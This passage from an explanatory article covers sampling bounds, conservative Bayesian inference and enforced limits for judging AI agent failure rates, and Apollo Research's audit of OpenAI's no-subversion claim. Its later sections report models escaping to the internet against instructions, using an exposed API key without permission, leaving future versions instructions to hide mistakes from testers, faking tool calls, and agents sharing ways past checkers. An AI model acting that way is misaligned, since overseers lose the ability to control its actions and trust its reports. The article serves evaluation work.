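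New users can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a sample of a million traces contains no failures, and one trace in 10,000 comes from hospital staff. The sample then includes about 100 hospital traces, and 100 traces without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. If hospitals later make up 1% of traffic, failures in their traces alone could reach about 300 per million traces overall, a hundred times the bound from the full sample.

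How much of the old count she can keep depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do with the old traces |
|---|---|
| New model version or system prompt | Restart the count, and treat the old record only as background evidence |
| New tool or permission | Restart the count for runs that can use it, and check whether other runs have changed |
| Different mix of users | Reweight each group's results by its new share of traffic |
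| New definition of failure | Grade the old traces again |
| Gradual change with no clear date | Use recent traces, or give older ones less weight |

Pooling traces from before and after an update can be badly misleading. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from almost zero to 100 per million. The evaluator has a million clean traces from before the update and reads 10,000 from after it. There is a 37% chance that all 10,000 will be clean. If they are, she will report an upper bound of 3 per million if she pools them with the old traces, which is far below the true rate, and 300 per million if she restarts the count.

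Discounting old traces is a compromise. If she reads 100,000 traces a day and multiplies the weight of each by 0.9 every day, a long clean record never counts for more than a million traces:

100,000 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000,000

Her bound therefore never falls below 3 per million. But the factor of 0.9 is a guess about how fast the system changes, so she can no longer call the result a 95% bound. If the failure rate jumps overnight to 5 per million, there is a 61% chance that the next day's sample will contain no failures and she will keep reporting 3 per million.

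The replay study found that failure rates vary from week to week within one deployment, so she also has a reason to sample continuously when no one has announced a change. But many failures may occur before a daily sample contains one. If she draws 100,000 traces from a billion each day, each trace has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. An average of 10,000 failures will therefore occur by the time one enters her sample, whatever the new failure rate is. A company might accept that many false claims about test results, but not that many deletions of hospital records.

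### Monitoring and expiry dates

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating the whole audit as monitoring. The auditor states a constraint that the system must satisfy, such as a maximum rate of unsafe replies, then keeps estimating the risk that the system violates it and intervenes when that risk becomes too high. The paper suggests building on statistical methods for sequential decisions, which include e-values.

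The proposal requires people to agree on the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues show why this is difficult using the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because its false-positive rates were higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that it was fair because a given score was equally accurate for each group. The two sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. Vadlamani and colleagues consider safety even less well defined, since much of the research relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it.

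The paper proposes the framework as a research direction and doesn't test it on a safety constraint. One fairness method it describes needs audit data that are *exchangeable* with the data used to set up the method, which roughly means that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. An update to the AI system can break that condition, so an auditor monitoring the system also has to check whether her method still applies.

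Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as software settings.

For the clean million traces, such a finding might give an upper bound of 3 failures per million for one model version with a fixed set of tools. It might lapse after three months, or sooner if hospitals exceed 0.1% of traffic or anyone changes the system prompt. Software can check most of these conditions. The time limit covers changes that nobody thought to list, such as a new attack that spreads among users while the company's settings stay the same.

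### Combining prior evidence with a clean sample

An evaluator may have evidence besides her sample, such as the record of a similar system or an analysis of the design. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the sample. But it normally requires a complete *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one.

Bishop and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011, and Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed it further. It requires an assessor to specify only part of a prior. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Many complete priors fit that statement. The method updates each of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer, as *Conservative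 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

Suppose that before sampling, an evaluator is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million. She then reads a million traces, finds no failures, and wants to know how confident she can be that the rate is below 1 in a million.

The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100 million, the highest rate that her statement allows. It puts the other 10% at 1 in a million. Of all the rates that would make her claim false, this one is the most likely to produce a clean sample. If θ is her prior confidence, a is 1 in 100 million, b is 1 in a million and n is the number of clean traces, then

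worst-case confidence = θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With a million clean traces, (1 − a)^n is 0.990 and (1 − b)^n is 0.368, which gives

(0.9 × 0.990) / (0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

The clean traces raised her worst-case confidence from 90% to about 96%. The next table shows how much this depends on her initial confidence.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100 million | After 1 million clean traces | After 3 million | After 10 million |
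|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.999% |
| 50% | 72.9% | 95.1% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 23.0% | 68.4% | 99.95% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is zero because, with no prior confidence, she can't rule out a prior that puts all the probability on a rate of 1 in a million. The rule of three would still give her a 95% upper bound of 1 in a million after three million clean traces. The 95% is how often such bounds are correct in repeated sampling, while the table shows her degree of belief about one system.

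If an evaluator's prior confidence is unfounded, her confidence after sampling is too. Suppose she is 90% confident that each of 1,000 systems fails only once in 100 million traces, but this is true of only 100 of them, and the other 900 fail once in a million traces. After a million traces from each system, about 99 of the 100 and 331 of the 900 will have clean records. She will claim 96% confidence in each of these 430 systems, but only 23% of them meet her claim.

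She would need about 230 million clean traces for a 90% upper bound of 1 in 100 million, so a modest sample cannot justify a prior this strong. The prior also cannot rest on the same million traces, or she would count them twice. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure, that the failure rate stays constant and that the traces are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the worst-case approach to cases where independence is in doubt.

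Povyakalo and colleagues use the method to find the smallest probability that a system will get through a given amount of future work without failing. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a failure can never occur, and has read a million clean traces:

| Further traces | Worst-case chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 97.4% |
| 10 million | 92.7% |
| 1 billion | 90.1% |

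The million clean traces raise the figure for the next billion by less than a tenth of a percentage point above her initial 90%. This is because the remaining 10% of her belief could lie at a failure rate of about 7 per billion traces. A system with that rate would almost always get through a million traces without a failure, but almost never through a billion.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes what Bishop and colleagues call *confidence bootstrapping*, a way to use such predictions. A company releases its system in stages and uses the record so far to limit how much risk it takes in the next stage. In the example, the company might allow another 100,000 traces and then recalculate.

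The same review describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who apply evidence about an old version of a system to a new one by assuming that the change was an improvement. If an evaluator is 96% confident that the old version's rate is within a limit, and 80% confident that an update has not raised it, she can be at least 76% confident that the new version meets the same limit before she reads any new traces. But she needs a reason for the 80%, and the experiment in which further training brought deception back shows that she can't take it for granted.

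### Limits that something else enforces

An evaluator can rarely justify confidence that a language model will never fail, because a model that chooses its words at random gives almost any reply some probability. She may be able to justify that confidence in a simple program that controls what the model can do. For example, the purchasing agent has a spending limit that caps how much it can misspend in each run. The evaluator can read the payment system's code and test it just below and just above the limit. The limit does not depend on the prompt, so she doesn't need to know how often rare prompts occur.

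Engineers of self-driving cars use a related design. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a "Doer/Checker/Fallback" arrangement, in which one component proposes an action, another checks it before the vehicle carries it out, and a fallback is ready if the check fails. For an AI agent with such a checker,

rate of harmful actions = rate of attempts × share of attempts that get through

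Suppose a million clean traces show that the agent attempts a harmful action at most 3 times per million traces. Testers then make 3,000 attempts to get past the checker, and it blocks them all, so at most about 1 in 1,000 should get through. Together, these results imply that at most about 3 harmful actions per billion traces get past the checker. The evaluator would need a billion clean traces to get the same bound by sampling alone. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so her confidence falls from 95% in each one to 90% in the combined bound.

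This calculation holds only if the testers' attempts resemble the agents'. Agents can keep trying, or share methods as those in the Hugging Face case did, until they find a gap the testers missed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results publicly, despite instructions to keep them private. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports another case, in which a model found an exposed API key (a password for a software service) and used it without permission.

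A limit therefore needs its own evidence:

- a list of every route by which the agent can act, including shared storage and stored passwords, with proof that the limit covers each one;
- results from skilled people and capable agents who have tried to break it;
- proof that the agent cannot alter the limit or the logs that record refusals;
- tests of what happens when the checker crashes, since it should then block actions instead of letting them through;
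- an alert whenever someone changes the settings.

An evaluator can't gather most of this by reading ordinary traces, because the agent may never test the limit in them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, and gives the example of whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments.

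Limits on actions can't prevent harm from what a system writes, such as dangerous instructions. A company may also loosen a limit because it makes an agent less useful, and any safety claim that relied on the limit should then lapse.

### The claim that Apollo is to assess

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot assessments by Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to assess four claims, including "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" (quoted from the announcement by thezvi).

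Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) phrases the question as "Whether subversion occurs during internal deployment". Apollo uses "subversion" to mean attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Unlike OpenAI's wording, which covers only what has already happened, Apollo's present tense could also cover what models will do next month.

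The claim about the past covers a finite record, so checking every trace could in principle settle it. A small random sample can't, because a single attempt would make the claim false. If the record held 10 million traces and one showed an attempt, a random sample of a million would have only a 10% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, Apollo would have to examine 9.5 million. It could scan them all automatically, but a scanner that detects 90% of attempts would still have a 10% chance of missing a single one, and a higher chance if the model had disguised it. Apollo will also examine whether reasoning related to subversion would be detectable, which affects how strongly a scan that finds nothing would support the claim.

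The result also depends on what counts as attempted subversion and as internal use. Engadget reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for its future versions on how to conceal mistakes or unusual behaviour from testers. That may be subversion, but it happened in training. The agents that faked tool calls in July did so during a benchmark test, which might not count as internal use. Apollo and OpenAI should settle such cases before anyone grades the traces, so that the findings can't influence the definitions.

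Apollo's access will determine which traces it can check. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will limit access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the audit's entire scope as covering part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused.

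If Apollo received only training records, every trace of internal use would have an inclusion probability of zero, and Apollo could not check this claim no matter how many records it read. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo says its reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

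Suppose Apollo established that no model attempted subversion during four months of internal use. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts from ignorance would then give a 50% chance that the next four months would also be free of attempts. That assumes the models and their work stay the same, but OpenAI released several new models in 2026 alone. Apollo will also examine whether training gives models an incentive for subversion. Its answer could be more useful for predicting later models' behaviour, if OpenAI trains them in a similar way.
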